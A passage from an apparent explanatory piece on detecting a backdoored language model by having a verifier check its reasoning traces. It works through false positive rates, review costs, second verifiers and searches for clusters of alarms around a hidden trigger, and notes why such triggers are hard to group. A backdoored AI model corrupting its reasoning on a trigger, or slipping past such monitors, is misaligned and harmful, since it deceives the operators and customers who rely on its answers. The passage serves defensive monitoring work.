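The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly 70 times lower than it is now, for half the alarms in the first row to be real. Catching all 100 corrupted traces instead of 95 would make almost no difference to the share of alarms that are real.

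The calculation also assumes that every trace unaffected by the backdoor is sound. If 3% of those traces contained ordinary mistakes, and the verifier caught them as reliably as it catches the backdoor, around 30% of all alarms would be for bad reasoning of some kind, but only 1% would be for the backdoor.

Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. A person who spends five minutes on each of the 7,088 flagged traces would need almost 600 hours. If the service instead sends each flagged question to a different model, it has to answer about 7% of its questions twice, which many businesses could afford. Running the same model again would be less useful, because the trigger would still be in the question.

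A second verifier could also check the flagged traces. If it caught 95% of the corrupted ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the sound ones, about 90 real alarms and 70 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two verifiers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because both may well misjudge the same traces. Only the flagged traces would need the second check, so an organisation could use a more expensive model for it. If that model belonged to an outside company, the organisation would have to share only about 7% of its traces.

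Operators can also look for patterns among the alarms. Suppose a backdoor acts on contracts that involve one particular company, and the service reviews 50 of them. A verifier with a 7% false positive rate should flag three or four if the model is clean, but 47 or 48 if the backdoor corrupts every trace and the verifier catches 95% of them. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for that many alarms, even though a single alarm is weak evidence. But it is hard to know how to group the traces, because a trigger such as an addition step doesn't correspond to any topic or customer. An operator would have to try many groupings, and some would show high alarm rates by chance or because the model is bad at that kind of problem.
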